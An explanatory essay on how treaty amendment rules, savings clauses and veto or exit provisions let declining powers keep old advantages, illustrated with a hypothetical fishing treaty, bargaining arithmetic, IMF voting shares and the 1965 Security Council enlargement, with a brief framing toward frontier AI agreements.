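# How treaty amendment rules and savings clauses preserve old advantages, and whether they would do so in frontier AI agreements

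## What are amendment rules, savings clauses and entrenchment?

A treaty may last for decades, but its terms often reflect how strong each side was when they signed it. Suppose two coastal states, Arden and Brea, agree to divide the cod in a shared sea, with 70 percent for Arden and 30 percent for Brea. Brea accepts because Arden has a larger fleet, a larger navy and other waters to fish in. The treaty has no end date and can change only if both governments agree. Thirty years later, Brea has the larger fleet and navy. It proposes equal shares, but Arden declines and continues to take 70 percent.

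A treaty's amendment rule sets who must agree before the text changes and whom the change then binds. The cod treaty's amendment rule gave Arden a veto. The default outcome is what applies if the parties fail to agree, and under the cod treaty the old shares continued. A treaty can also contain a savings clause, which shields stated rights, claims, laws or earlier treaties from the effect of the new one. A grandfather clause is a savings clause that protects what a party already had or did on a set date. The cod treaty would have had one if it had exempted every boat that Arden licensed before signature. Entrenchment means that a rule favouring a party survives after that party has lost the power that won it the rule.

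Governments negotiating a frontier AI agreement, which would limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems, would also have to write such clauses, possibly without agreeing on which of them was ahead. They could draw on experience with older treaties and on the general law of treaties.

### The default law

Where a treaty has no rule on amendment or exit, general international law supplies one. Most of that law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in 1980 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Aust (2006) describes the convention's rules as largely residual, meaning that states may depart from many of them by writing different terms into a treaty.

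By 2006 only 105 of about 191 states had joined the Convention, and Borgen (2005), in *Resolving Treaty Conflicts*, notes that the United States had signed but not ratified it. According to Aust, courts and governments still rely on the Convention in disputes between states that never joined, on the mostly unspoken assumption that it restates customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding.

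Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, so in a treaty between two states each has a veto. Article 40 covers treaties with more parties. Every contracting state must receive notice of a proposed amendment, and each may take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating the new text. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it, because an amendment is itself an agreement, and under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. A party that declines an amendment is in effect an outsider to it and keeps its rights under the old text.

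Two versions of the treaty are then in force. The new text applies between states that accepted it, and the old text applies to every pair that includes a holdout. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, count the result in pairs. Six parties make 15 pairs. If one party holds out, the old text still governs 5 of them. If two hold out, it governs 9, so a third of the parties can keep the old text in force for more than half of the pairs. With n parties and k holdouts, the number of pairs under the old text is n(n − 1)/2 − (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2.

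Some rules cannot differ from state to state in this way. A 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child enlarged the treaty's expert committee from ten members to eighteen. Under the treaty, the amendment bound only the states that accepted it, so when it took effect in November 2002, the committee would have had eighteen members for those states and ten for the rest. According to the United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), the parties treated the change as binding on everyone. Presumably few governments minded a larger committee. If a state does mind, because the rule allocates votes or shares of a single fish stock, its right to stay out of the amendment comes close to a veto.

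The other parties have limited ways to bypass a party that refuses an amendment. Article 41 lets two or more parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not address such changes, their deal must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, or undermine the treaty's object and purpose. If the cod treaty had five parties, four of them could not use Article 41 to cut Arden's catch.

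A new treaty on the same subject faces a similar obstacle under Article 30. If all the parties to the old treaty join the new one, the old one applies only where the two are compatible. If some stay out, each pair of states follows the treaty that both have joined, so a state keeps its old rights when its partners sign a new treaty without it. If a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, earlier or later, the other treaty prevails. This provision gives many savings clauses their force. Obligations under the United Nations Charter override those under any other treaty.

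Borgen finds these rules inadequate. They cover only treaties on the "same subject-matter", a phrase whose meaning lawyers dispute, and they give little help to a state that has made incompatible promises. In his example, State A promises State B market access no worse than any other state enjoys, and later joins a regional treaty whose members must reserve their best terms for one another. Article 30 leaves both promises in force, so A has to break one. Borgen argues that how states settle such conflicts depends largely on power and politics, and little on legal principle. The law may therefore preserve a state's old advantage against a later treaty, but its partner may still decide that breaking the old promise is safer than breaking the new one.

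A party that cannot change a treaty may be able to leave it. Article 54 permits withdrawal under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 forbids it unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Article 44 increases what a party loses by leaving, because a state must normally withdraw from the whole treaty and not just the clause it dislikes. If the cod treaty also let Brea's boats use Arden's harbours, Brea would lose the harbours along with the quota. Under Article 70, withdrawal does not affect rights and legal situations that the treaty has already created.

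That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, which looks at first as if it were written for Brea. In the text that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed, the conditions are strict, and a state must meet all of them:

- The change is fundamental, and it concerns circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
- The parties did not foresee it.
- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
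- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

A state cannot use the plea if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change. Under Article 45, it can also lose the plea by going along with the treaty after learning the facts.

A shift in power alone will rarely meet the conditions of Article 62. Governments know that fleets and economies grow at different rates, so Arden can argue that both sides foresaw the possibility. Arden's strength may explain why Brea signed, but that does not make it an essential basis of both parties' consent. The last condition is probably the hardest for Brea to meet, because its duty to stop fishing at 30 percent has become more irritating but no larger. Brea would have a better argument if the treaty had expressly tied the shares to the size of the fleets, though it would still have to show that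 its obligations had been transformed. Staying outside the Vienna Convention would not help Brea either, because Aust reports that the International Court of Justice treated Article 62 as broadly reflecting customary law in judgments of 1973 and 1997.

### Four kinds of amendment rule

Many treaties replace the default with their own amendment procedure. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment procedures in 335 of them. A full procedure specifies who must vote for the new text, how many states must then ratify (formally accept) it before it takes effect, and which states it binds. Four kinds of rule matter most for a state trying to keep an old advantage.

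The simplest amendment rule is unanimity. Under Article 236 of the European Economic Community Treaty of 1957, amendments took effect only "after being ratified by all Member States". The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this. A majority of the parties may adopt an amendment, but only with "no State Party casting a negative vote", so one state can block it, though only by attending and voting against it.

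Other treaties let a majority bring an amendment into force only for the states that accept it. Under the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000), an amendment is "binding on those States Parties which have expressed their consent", and the other parties remain bound by the old text. The United Nations handbook describes this arrangement as the usual one, but says it causes serious problems because parties to the same treaty end up under different regimes.

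A majority can also bind every party. Under Article 121(4) of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, an amendment enters into force "for all States Parties" one year after "seven-eighths of them" have ratified it. A separate rule covers one class of amendments. No single state can veto an amendment under the seven-eighths rule, so stopping one depends on reaching the blocking share, the smallest share of votes that can stop a decision. In a treaty with 120 parties and this rule, 105 would have to ratify, so 16 could block an amendment by not ratifying it.

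Finally, a treaty may require a majority that includes named states. Amendments to the United Nations Charter need ratification by two thirds of the members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". A ratified amendment binds every member, even those that voted against it, but none can come into force if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States refuses to ratify it. A variant in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gives each state a veto over changes to its own emission target. The parties may change Annex B, which lists the national targets, "only with the written consent of the Party concerned".

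These rules protect a declining state to different degrees. Unanimity gives it a veto, as does a rule requiring the consent of named states if it is one of them. If amendments bind only the states that accept them, it cannot stop the others from adopting new terms among themselves, but it can keep the old terms for itself. If a majority can bind every party, it is protected only if it can gather enough opposition to block an amendment or is willing to leave the treaty.

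States have rarely used that last kind. Bélanger and Morin surveyed 491 amendment procedures, using categories that overlap with the four kinds above. About 54 percent give every party a veto over either the adoption of an amendment or its entry into force. Another 39 percent let a majority adopt amendments and the minority opt out. Only 6 percent bind the minority or force it out of the treaty. By 2015, treaties that required every party to consent both to an amendment and to being bound by it had been amended 0.87 times on average, compared with 2.75 times for treaties with a majority and an opt-out. This gap overstates the effect of the veto, because drafters often use the looser procedure for technical annexes, which need frequent updates anyway.

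In the survey, vetoes were also more common in treaties to which the United States or Russia was a party, and in treaties whose members differed widely in economic size. Bélanger and Morin suggest that powerful states prefer rules that leave their bargaining power intact. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it, because vetoes are also more common in treaties with few members, and environmental treaties may be a poor guide to treaties about weapons or voting rights.

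### Three kinds of savings clause

An amendment rule protects the whole text of a treaty from change. A savings clause is a part of that text that shields one particular thing from the treaty's effects. Removing the clause takes an amendment, so the amendment rule helps protect that thing too.

Some savings clauses protect other treaties. The Tampere Convention of 1998, on telecommunications for disaster relief, "shall not affect the rights and obligations of States Parties" that derive from other agreements or from international law. Article 311(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is narrower, protecting earlier agreements only if they are compatible with the Convention and do not interfere with the other parties' rights or duties under it.

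A second kind of savings clause protects laws or practices inside a state. Nothing in the 1979 convention on discrimination against women "shall affect any provisions that are more conducive to the achievement of equality" in a party's own legislation. This clause makes the treaty a minimum standard, because it protects only laws that go further than the treaty. It has no cut-off date, so it covers both existing and future laws. A grandfather clause instead exempts whatever a party was doing on a set date, good or bad. It is the form most likely to preserve an early lead, since a latecomer has nothing to exempt.

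The remaining kind of clause protects unsettled claims. Under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which has typical wording, the Convention's provisions "shall not prejudge any question" about a treaty that arises from the succession of states, a state's international responsibility or the outbreak of hostilities. Drafters can use the same wording for rival territorial claims, so that no government gives up its position by signing. Such a clause awards nothing to either side, but in practice it may benefit whichever side holds the territory while the question stays open.

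### A test for entrenchment

An old rule that is still in force proves little by itself. A claim of entrenchment needs evidence of four things:

1. A rule, meaning an identifiable treaty provision or an exemption from one.
2. A beneficiary, meaning a party that gets more under the rule than it would get under the proposed replacement.
3. A loss of relative power, so that the beneficiary is weaker against the other parties than when it obtained the rule, on some measure that mattered to the original bargain.
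4. A change that another party sought and that the beneficiary blocked, whether by veto, by a blocking share or by relying on an exemption.

The cod treaty meets all four conditions. If Arden still had the larger fleet and navy, its 70 percent share would reflect its ordinary power. If several states shared the sea, Brea's proposal could fail through deadlock among the challengers over new shares, even if Arden blocked nothing.

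The fourth condition separates entrenchment from ordinary stability, which all the parties may want. Two neighbours usually prefer a fixed border to one that moves with the size of their armies, and under Article 62 a state cannot plead changed circumstances to escape a boundary treaty. Fishing companies rely on quotas when they decide to buy boats. Brea might prefer a dependable 30 percent to a new dispute every spring, and as long as it asks for nothing more, the unchanged text is not evidence that Arden is holding it back.

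This condition can make the test miss an entrenched rule, because a government that expects a refusal may never make a proposal. The test can also wrongly count a rule as entrenched when a government tables an amendment mainly to please voters at home and is content to see it fail. Private diplomatic records can sometimes settle such cases, but they are rarely open for recent treaties.

A beneficiary's loss of power is harder to establish in some fields than in others. Inspectors can count boats and warheads, but where the parties have no agreed measure of strength, they may disagree about whether the beneficiary has lost any. Each side can then describe the same treaty honestly and conclude that the other is wrong.

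## How can a party that has lost power keep an old rule in force?

Arden keeps its 70 percent of the cod because the treaty changes only if both governments agree and because Brea has not left it. In any treaty, a declining party likewise depends on its ability to block an amendment and on how much the others would lose by leaving. Simple arithmetic shows how much each is worth. It is harder to explain why the parties do not negotiate a deal to replace the rule.

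### Holding enough votes to block

Many international organisations decide by vote, and some give more votes to members with bigger economies or contributions. Suppose that a decision needs a fraction q of all the votes and that one party holds a fraction s. If that party votes no, the others can assemble at most 1 − s, which is too little whenever 1 − s is below q. The party can therefore block alone if

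s > 1 − q.

When q is 85 percent, the majority that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires for its most important decisions, a party needs more than 15 percent of the votes to block a decision alone. A party whose share falls from 30 percent to 16 percent has lost almost half its votes but keeps its full veto, because the others hold only 84 percent. If its share falls to 14 percent, it can block a decision only with an ally that has a few votes of its own.

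A party that is losing votes can also keep its veto by negotiating a higher voting threshold. Under an 80 percent rule, a party with 22 percent of the votes can block a decision, but a party with 17 percent cannot, because the others hold 83 percent. If the threshold rises to 85 percent, 17 percent is enough to block. The party cannot impose that change, so it does best to negotiate while it still has a veto. It can refuse a cut from 22 to 17 percent unless the others raise the threshold to 85 percent at the same time.

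If changing vote shares requires the same majority, the party can also protect its share. With 16 percent of the votes under an 85 percent rule, it can block any proposal to cut its share to 14 percent. But if a formula adjusts the shares automatically as economies grow, there is no proposal to block. New members can also dilute the party's share. Suppose the party holds 16 of 100 votes and a simple majority can admit new members. If the new members bring another 10 votes, the party has 16 of 110, or 14.5 percent, and loses its veto.

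The value of a veto also depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. If the cod shares expired every five years, Arden could still refuse equal shares, but it would then have no guaranteed quota.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, built a theory around this point in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), which compares German federalism with the European Community. When governments first negotiate a joint policy, each can still act alone if the talks fail, so those that want the policy have to offer terms the others will accept. Once the policy exists, it continues unless they agree to change it. A government that benefits from it can hold out, and if decisions need unanimity or close to it, the policy may survive after most members have turned against it. The theory fitted the Community well at the time, because its members had made most of their ordinary legislation by unanimity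 from the early 1960s until the 1980s. It explains why joint policies are hard to change, but the member holding out need not have lost any power and may always have been weak.

### What it costs to leave

Arden's veto stops Brea from changing the treaty, but Brea can still leave. The more Brea would lose by leaving, the more Arden can get in return for its consent.

Suppose that the old shares cost Brea 10 a year compared with equal shares, while Arden gains only 4 a year from them because its smaller fleet makes poorer use of the extra fish. Leaving would cost Brea 15 a year in lost harbours and trade, which is more than the 10 it would save, so Brea stays, and Arden knows that it will. To get Arden's consent to equal shares, Brea would have to pay at least the 4 a year that Arden would give up, and it would pay no more than the 10 it would save.

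If Brea loses only 6 by leaving, it still comes out 4 ahead, so its threat to leave is credible. It will not pay Arden more than 6, because it can get the same relief by leaving. Arden would have nothing if Brea left, so it will accept anything above 0. The price now lies between 0 and 6.

This calculation assumes that Brea's departure would end Arden's gain and that Arden would lose nothing else. But if Brea's boats fished without limit after Brea left, Arden might lose a further 3 a year, and it would then pay Brea up to 3 to accept equal shares and stay. If the treaty had other parties, Arden might keep part of its gain from them and ask for more.

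| Brea's exit cost | What happens to Arden if Brea leaves | Lowest price of consent | Highest price of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Brea does not leave | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | It loses its gain of 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | It loses its gain of 4 and a further 3 | −3 | 6 |
| 6 | It keeps 2 of its gain of 4 | 2 | 6 |

It is hard to measure how much a state would lose by leaving an international organisation. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) reports that states leaving economic organisations suffered limited material losses on average. However, withdrawal made them less likely to win an elected seat on the United Nations Security Council and made other states less likely to sign treaties with them. These averages describe states that chose to leave, and states tend to leave when they have little to lose. A state that stayed because leaving would have been too damaging might have lost much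 more.

A state can also leave an institution more easily when it has an alternative. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that old members concede more when dissatisfied ones can turn to a rival institution. He compares the World Bank, whose borrowers and donors can use regional development banks instead, with the IMF, which has had few competitors. Lipscy finds that the World Bank adjusted more readily as members' economic weight changed. The two institutions have almost the same members, so differences in those states' overall power cannot explain the result.

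A state with outside options can use them as a threat without leaving. *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (Kruck and Zangl, 2020) describes how, in 2012, China sought an agreement with the United States on more even-handed IMF surveillance of members' economies by threatening to disengage from the IMF's efforts to contain the financial crisis. A state can also promise something in return for consent, as India did in 2008 when it offered to accept international safeguards on its nuclear activities in exchange for recognition, in practice, as a nuclear power. In Kruck and Zangl's view, threats improve the terms a challenger can expect but raise the risk of no agreement, while promises make agreement more likely, but on terms that may suit the other side better.

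### Why the parties may fail to strike a deal

In the cod example, the old shares cost Brea 10 a year and bring Arden only 4. Changing them would therefore produce a net gain of 6 a year for the two to divide, and sensible governments should be able to agree on a price. If they always did, Arden could use its veto to get a payment, but the old rule would not stay in force for long.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers the same puzzle in the case of war. War is costly, so two rational states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He argues that an explanation of war must show what stops the two sides from agreeing on such a settlement, as well as why a leader might expect to gain from fighting. He finds two explanations convincing, private information and promises that the other side cannot trust. Both also apply to a blocked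 amendment, although the parties to a treaty lose much less when they fail to agree.

Private information makes agreement harder because each side has a reason to lie about it. Suppose that leaving is too expensive for Brea, and that Brea thinks Arden is equally likely to gain 4 or 9 a year from the old shares. If Brea offers just over 9, Arden accepts either way, and Brea keeps a little under 1 a year. If Brea offers just over 4, Arden accepts only if its gain is 4, but Brea then keeps nearly 6. The low offer is worth nearly 3 on average, so Brea makes it. If Arden's gain is 9, it refuses, and the old rule stays in force even though any price between 9 and 10 would have suited both sides. Brea would do better with the high offer only if it put the chance that Arden's gain was 4 below about one in six. Powell (2006) describes the general problem as a trade-off between risk and return, since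 a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the state making it.

Arden cannot solve the problem by stating its true gain, because it would claim 9 in either case. Brea has the same problem with its exit cost. If leaving would cost Brea 6 but Arden believes it would cost 15, Arden may ask for 8 and treat Brea's refusal as a bluff. Brea could prove it wasn't bluffing by leaving, but then it would no longer need Arden's consent.

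Each side can make its claims more believable by holding out. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation as bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. A state that loses little from having no agreement can afford to wait longer, so its waiting is evidence of a strong position. Fearon argues that states bargain harder when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Political scientists had usually argued that such states cooperate more easily, and Fearon accepts that a deal between them is easier to enforce. The cod treaty has no end date, so Arden and Brea have good reason to fight over every percentage point of a new quota.

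The other difficulty is that a party may not trust the other side to keep its word. Suppose Brea promises Arden 7 a year in exchange for equal shares. Once the amendment takes effect, Arden can no longer withhold its consent, and Brea can save 7 a year by stopping the payments. The parties can reduce this risk by writing the payments into the treaty or agreeing on one large sum in advance, but a sum that compensates Arden for decades of lost catch may be more than Brea's parliament will approve.

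Trust is especially hard to establish when the parties are bargaining over votes, because a party that gives up votes today is weaker in every later negotiation. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyzes this kind of bargain. Suppose Arden has 16 percent of the votes under an 85 percent rule, and the others ask it to accept 14 percent so that votes match the size of fleets. The change is worth 10 a year to them. Arden would lose only 4 a year in influence over ordinary business, but it would also lose its veto, which protects other rules worth 8 a year to it. If Arden trusts the others to leave those rules alone, it will accept a little over 4 a year in return. If it does not, it will ask for at least 12, which is more than they will offer, so the deal can fail even if the others sincerely intend to leave the rules alone.

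The parties could preserve the veto by raising the required majority to 87 percent, so that a party with a 14 percent share could still block a decision. This would end the dispute over shares without removing the older privilege.

Fearon's account of preventive war has a similar structure. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears what the rising state will demand later. Fearon argues that the growth in power is not enough to cause such a war, because the rising state could offer concessions now and in the future. The difficulty is that it cannot bind itself to keep making them. Arden has a milder fear, that if it agrees to equal shares this year, Brea may ask for 60 percent in five years.

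Some disputes may also be hard to settle because what is at stake, such as a single reserved seat, seems impossible to divide. Fearon finds this explanation less persuasive because governments can usually offer a payment or a concession on another issue.

Another obstacle arises when the gains from a change are spread across many states. If ten states would each gain 1 a year and Arden wants 4 in return for agreeing, their combined gain is more than enough to meet its demand. But no state gains enough to do so alone, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. They need someone to organise them, and they need something to offer that Arden wants.

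Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that powerful states make this kind of organisation difficult. These states prefer many narrow agreements to one broad one, and one-off negotiations to permanent bodies with their own authority. When weaker states begin to gain influence in a forum, powerful states move the subject to another one. This fragments the law, so weaker states struggle to form lasting coalitions or trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. If fish, harbours and tariffs were in three treaties with different members, Brea would find it harder to assemble a package for Arden.

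Benvenisti and Downs write mainly about states still strong enough to choose the forum. A declining state may benefit from old divisions between forums without being able to create new ones. Fragmentation can also hurt it, because a second forum on the same subject is one of the outside options that Lipscy emphasizes.

### Why weaker states accept these rules

Other states would have little reason to join a treaty that a powerful state had written to suit itself and made impossible to change. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) describes the exchange that persuades them. A state that has just won a major war knows that its lead will shrink, so it uses that lead to set up institutions that will keep favouring it. In return, it accepts limits on how it uses its power in the meantime. Weaker states get protection early, when they need it most, and the leading state gets an order that may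 outlast its dominance.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, turn a similar idea into a formal model. It has a core of members who can win a vote and a weak group who expect to lose it. After the organisation has formed, the core can propose a change that benefits itself at the expense of the weak. Suppose that the original terms are worth 8 a year to the weak members, and that leaving without any legal right to do so would cost them 5 on top of the benefits they would lose. The outcome depends on which safeguards they have:

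- With no veto and no right to leave, they will put up with changes that cost them as much as 13. They end up at −5, which is no better than leaving.
- With a free right to leave, they will accept changes that cost them up to 8, and they end up at 0.
- With a veto, they accept no change that hurts them, and they keep the full 8.

These figures leave out a part of the model that covers members who gain by leaving while others remain bound. They also depend on the assumption that the core uses every advantage to the full, which Daßler and colleagues doubt would happen in practice.

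The weak members would refuse to join on the first set of terms. They would prefer a veto to a right to leave, but the core would rather offer the right to leave, since it can still change the rules in its own favour. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) describes a bargain of this kind among the founders of the IMF in 1944, in which the Western powers got weighted votes and the smaller countries got an exit clause. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that the possibility of withdrawal "acts as a brake" on members with large voting power.

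The veto is the most valuable of these safeguards for a state that has lost power. A founding power that can no longer win votes fears, as small states did at the beginning, that a majority will rewrite the rules at its expense. Daßler and colleagues argue that declining powers now extract concessions or obstruct organisations by using safeguards meant for weaker members. An exit clause also lets a declining power threaten to leave, but it does less to preserve an old rule because it makes leaving easier for challengers too.

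### What the counts of treaty clauses show

If the model is right, exit clauses should be more common where members lack a veto. To test this, Daßler and colleagues examined the founding treaties of 264 international organisations created between 1944 and 2014. They found exit clauses in the treaties of 39 of the 94 organisations that decided by unanimity (41 percent), 57 percent of the 122 that decided by majority with one vote per state, and 77 percent of the 48 with weighted votes. The final paper, *Insuring the Weak* (2024), covers organisations created between 1945 and 2005 and also concludes that vetoes and exit rights act as substitutes.

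The pattern persists after controlling for differences in members' power, the number of members, the subject of the organisation and other factors. With those controls, the predicted chance that an organisation has an exit clause is about 40 percent under unanimity and almost 70 percent under other voting rules. This calculation covers 171 organisations, because data are missing for the rest. The result is also some evidence against a simpler explanation, that governments add exit clauses because they fear unexpected shocks. If that were the reason, the clauses should be about equally common under every voting rule, since states that feared being hit alone would want a way out under any of them.

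Huysmans finds related evidence in the convention that drafted the European Union's exit clause. Among 94 delegates, those whose countries differed more from the rest of the Union tended to be more supportive of a right to leave.

Where every member has a veto, the founding treaty is also less likely to give members an express right to leave. Of the 94 organisations that require unanimity, 55 were founded without an exit clause, so a dissatisfied member had to rely on the Vienna Convention's restrictive default. Vetoes and barriers to leaving, which both help a declining party, thus often occur together. However, the data cover voting rules for an organisation's decisions in general, and some treaties have a different rule for amendments.

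The study's data also describe organisations at their foundation, so they cannot show whether a veto kept an old rule in force after power had shifted. Daßler and colleagues state that their hypothesis is "not claimed to be causal", because founders choose the voting rule and the exit clause at the same time, in response to circumstances that researchers can barely observe. The data omit organisations that never formed because weak states refused the terms. Even a record of later withdrawals would be hard to interpret, since in the model a credible exit right restrains the core without anyone having to use it.

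Bélanger and Morin's survey of environmental treaties addresses the question more directly because it counts amendments. Treaties with easier amendment procedures were not consistently amended more often. Those that required unanimity only at adoption, and then let parties stay out, had 0.62 amendments on average, compared with 0.87 for those that required every party's consent both at adoption and afterward. Treaties in which a majority could bind everyone or force the minority out averaged 1.40, about half the rate of those that combined majority adoption with an opt-out. If vetoes were the main obstacle to change, the easier procedure should have produced more amendments in both comparisons.

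Other differences between the treaties probably explain part of this. The median treaty with the strictest procedure had 8 parties, compared with 38 for those that allow amendment by majority with an opt-out, and eight governments can often agree informally. The survey also does not record failed proposals, so it cannot be used to distinguish entrenchment from ordinary stability.

*Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* (Boockmann and Thurner 2002) suggests another reason for rigid procedures, which is that governments want to protect investments they cannot reverse. Once a state has rebuilt its power stations to comply with a treaty, its partners could exploit that spending in a renegotiation. If it expects them to, it may not invest at all. In their collection of 400 treaties and supplementary texts, Boockmann and Thurner found that procedures had become less flexible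 since the 1970s, which they attribute to more demanding obligations. Bélanger and Morin, with a larger and later collection, found no clear trend in the kinds of procedure. The two studies classify treaties differently, and Boockmann and Thurner left a precise test of their explanation to later research, so the trend is weak support for it. The explanation is still plausible, and it would account for many vetoes even where no leading state was trying to protect itself against a loss of power.

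### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that treaty rules themselves do much to preserve old advantages. John Mearsheimer is the best-known defender of this view. As Paul, Wivel and He summarise it in *How International Organizations Promote or Detract from Peaceful Change*, international organisations reflect the power politics of the day, and strong states use them when convenient and ignore them when not. On this account, a treaty only records a bargain that power continues to support, so a rule that seems to outlast its founder's power has survived either because the founder is still stronger than it looks or because the rising states do not care enough to break the rule.

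In the cod example, if Brea loses nothing by leaving and its exit does Arden no further harm, Arden's veto is worthless and the realists are right. If Brea would lose a lot by leaving, the veto is valuable even though Arden is weaker. The value of a veto therefore depends largely on how much the states that want change would lose by leaving, and powerful states usually lose less than others. A very large power may be able to build its own institution, while a middle-sized one has to live with the existing rules. Realists can answer that the threat of these losses is itself a form of power, since other states can inflict some of them on the one that leaves. That is partly true, but some of the losses come from the treaty itself. Brea would lose its harbour rights because the negotiators put them in the same treaty as the cod rules.

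The evidence partly supports both sides. Kruck and Zangl conclude that power shifts put pressure on institutions but don't automatically change them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules simply reflect power. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) compare twelve cases and find that a dissatisfied state's power to block affects how it challenges an institution. This would be surprising if formal powers had no influence of their own.

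*Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* distinguishes routine bargaining from decisions to admit new members. In routine bargaining, how benefits are shared depends more on states' political and economic leverage than on the formal rules, and weak states do badly. When an organisation wants to admit new members, a weak state can threaten to block their accession and win concessions it could not otherwise get. A veto thus seems to help a weak party most when the others urgently want something that needs its consent. A declining state that only wants to keep what it has can veto proposed changes, but it may still lose ground in routine business that never comes to a vote.

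## When have founding powers kept votes and ranks that no longer matched their weight?

In the 1940s, the winners of the Second World War wrote their rank into the rules of the institutions they founded. Five of them took permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and the United States took the largest block of votes in the IMF and the World Bank. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) let only the same five states among its parties keep nuclear weapons. Power has shifted considerably since then, but these privileges have mostly survived, though for different reasons in each case.

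### The Security Council

Article 23 of the UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, any decision that is not procedural needs the agreement of all five permanent members, so each has a veto. Under Article 108, each can also block a Charter amendment by refusing to ratify it, even after two thirds of the General Assembly's members have adopted it. Article 109 allows for a general conference to review the Charter, but the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications, and no such conference has ever met.

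The five permanent members have nevertheless ratified an enlargement of the Security Council that most of them did not vote for. Between 1945 and 1965 the United Nations grew from 51 members to 114, and the number from Africa and Asia rose from 13 to 61. The Council still had eleven seats, six of them elected. Regions quarrelled over the elected seats, and some states split a two-year term. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, for a total of fifteen, and to raise the majority needed for a decision from seven votes to nine. It reserved five of the ten elected seats for African and Asian states.

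The General Assembly approved the larger Security Council by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. The permanent members have no veto in the Assembly, so they could not stop the amendment at this stage, but any of them could still have blocked it by refusing to ratify. All five ratified it. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* gives the date of entry into force as 31 August 1965, one day before the Assembly's deadline.

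President Johnson had to explain the American decision because he needed the Senate's consent. His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, wrote that the United States had abstained only because agreement on the size of the enlargement came too late and too suddenly for proper study. Johnson told senators that the amendments would "fully protect the basic interests of the permanent members", since the veto would not change. Rusk added that new seats would ease pressure to take seats from the regions that held them.

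By April 1965, 63 states had ratified, out of the 76 needed. The Soviet Union had long refused to consider any Charter amendment while Taipei held China's seat, yet it was the first permanent member to ratify. A permanent member that refused would have blocked a change that dozens of African and Asian governments had already accepted, while Washington and Moscow were competing for their support. That probably mattered more than Johnson's arguments, which he had chosen to reassure senators. This is an inference, however, and London and Paris may have had other reasons to ratify.

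The five permanent members lost some collective power when the Council was enlarged. No veto applies to procedural questions, but the five could previously block a procedural motion by voting together, because it needed seven votes and there were only six elected members. The enlarged Council has ten elected members, who can provide the required nine votes on their own. On other questions, the permanent members now need four elected members to vote with them instead of two. Each of the five kept its individual veto over those questions and over any later change to the Charter.

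Later growth in membership has undone much of the enlargement's effect. Just before the enlargement, 109 states without a permanent seat competed for six places, or about 18 states for each place. The enlargement lowered that ratio to 11. With 193 members, it has risen to about 19.

Members have amended the Charter only twice since 1965, to adjust the voting rule in Article 109 and to enlarge the Economic and Social Council again. Every later plan for the Security Council has failed before any permanent member had to decide whether to ratify it. *Three-phased approach towards charter amendment* reports that the Assembly decided in November 1998 that any reform of the Security Council would need the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members. With 193 members, a plan needs 129 votes, so 65 states can stop it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

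The challengers have never come close to agreeing on a plan. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats, four for themselves and two for African states. Italy, Mexico, Pakistan and other regional rivals wanted only more elected seats. The African Union insisted that new permanent members get the veto at once, while the four were willing to postpone it. The four never put their proposal to a vote. African states alone now have 54 votes in the General Assembly, 11 short of the number needed to block a reform.

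China and the United States also opposed that text, so it might well have failed at ratification even if the Assembly had adopted it. The veto affects negotiations before anyone uses it. Governments have little reason to make painful compromises over a plan that they expect China or the United States to refuse. The main proposals also leave the existing vetoes alone because nobody expects the five permanent members to surrender them. Still, disagreement among the other members is enough to explain why the plans failed in the Assembly.

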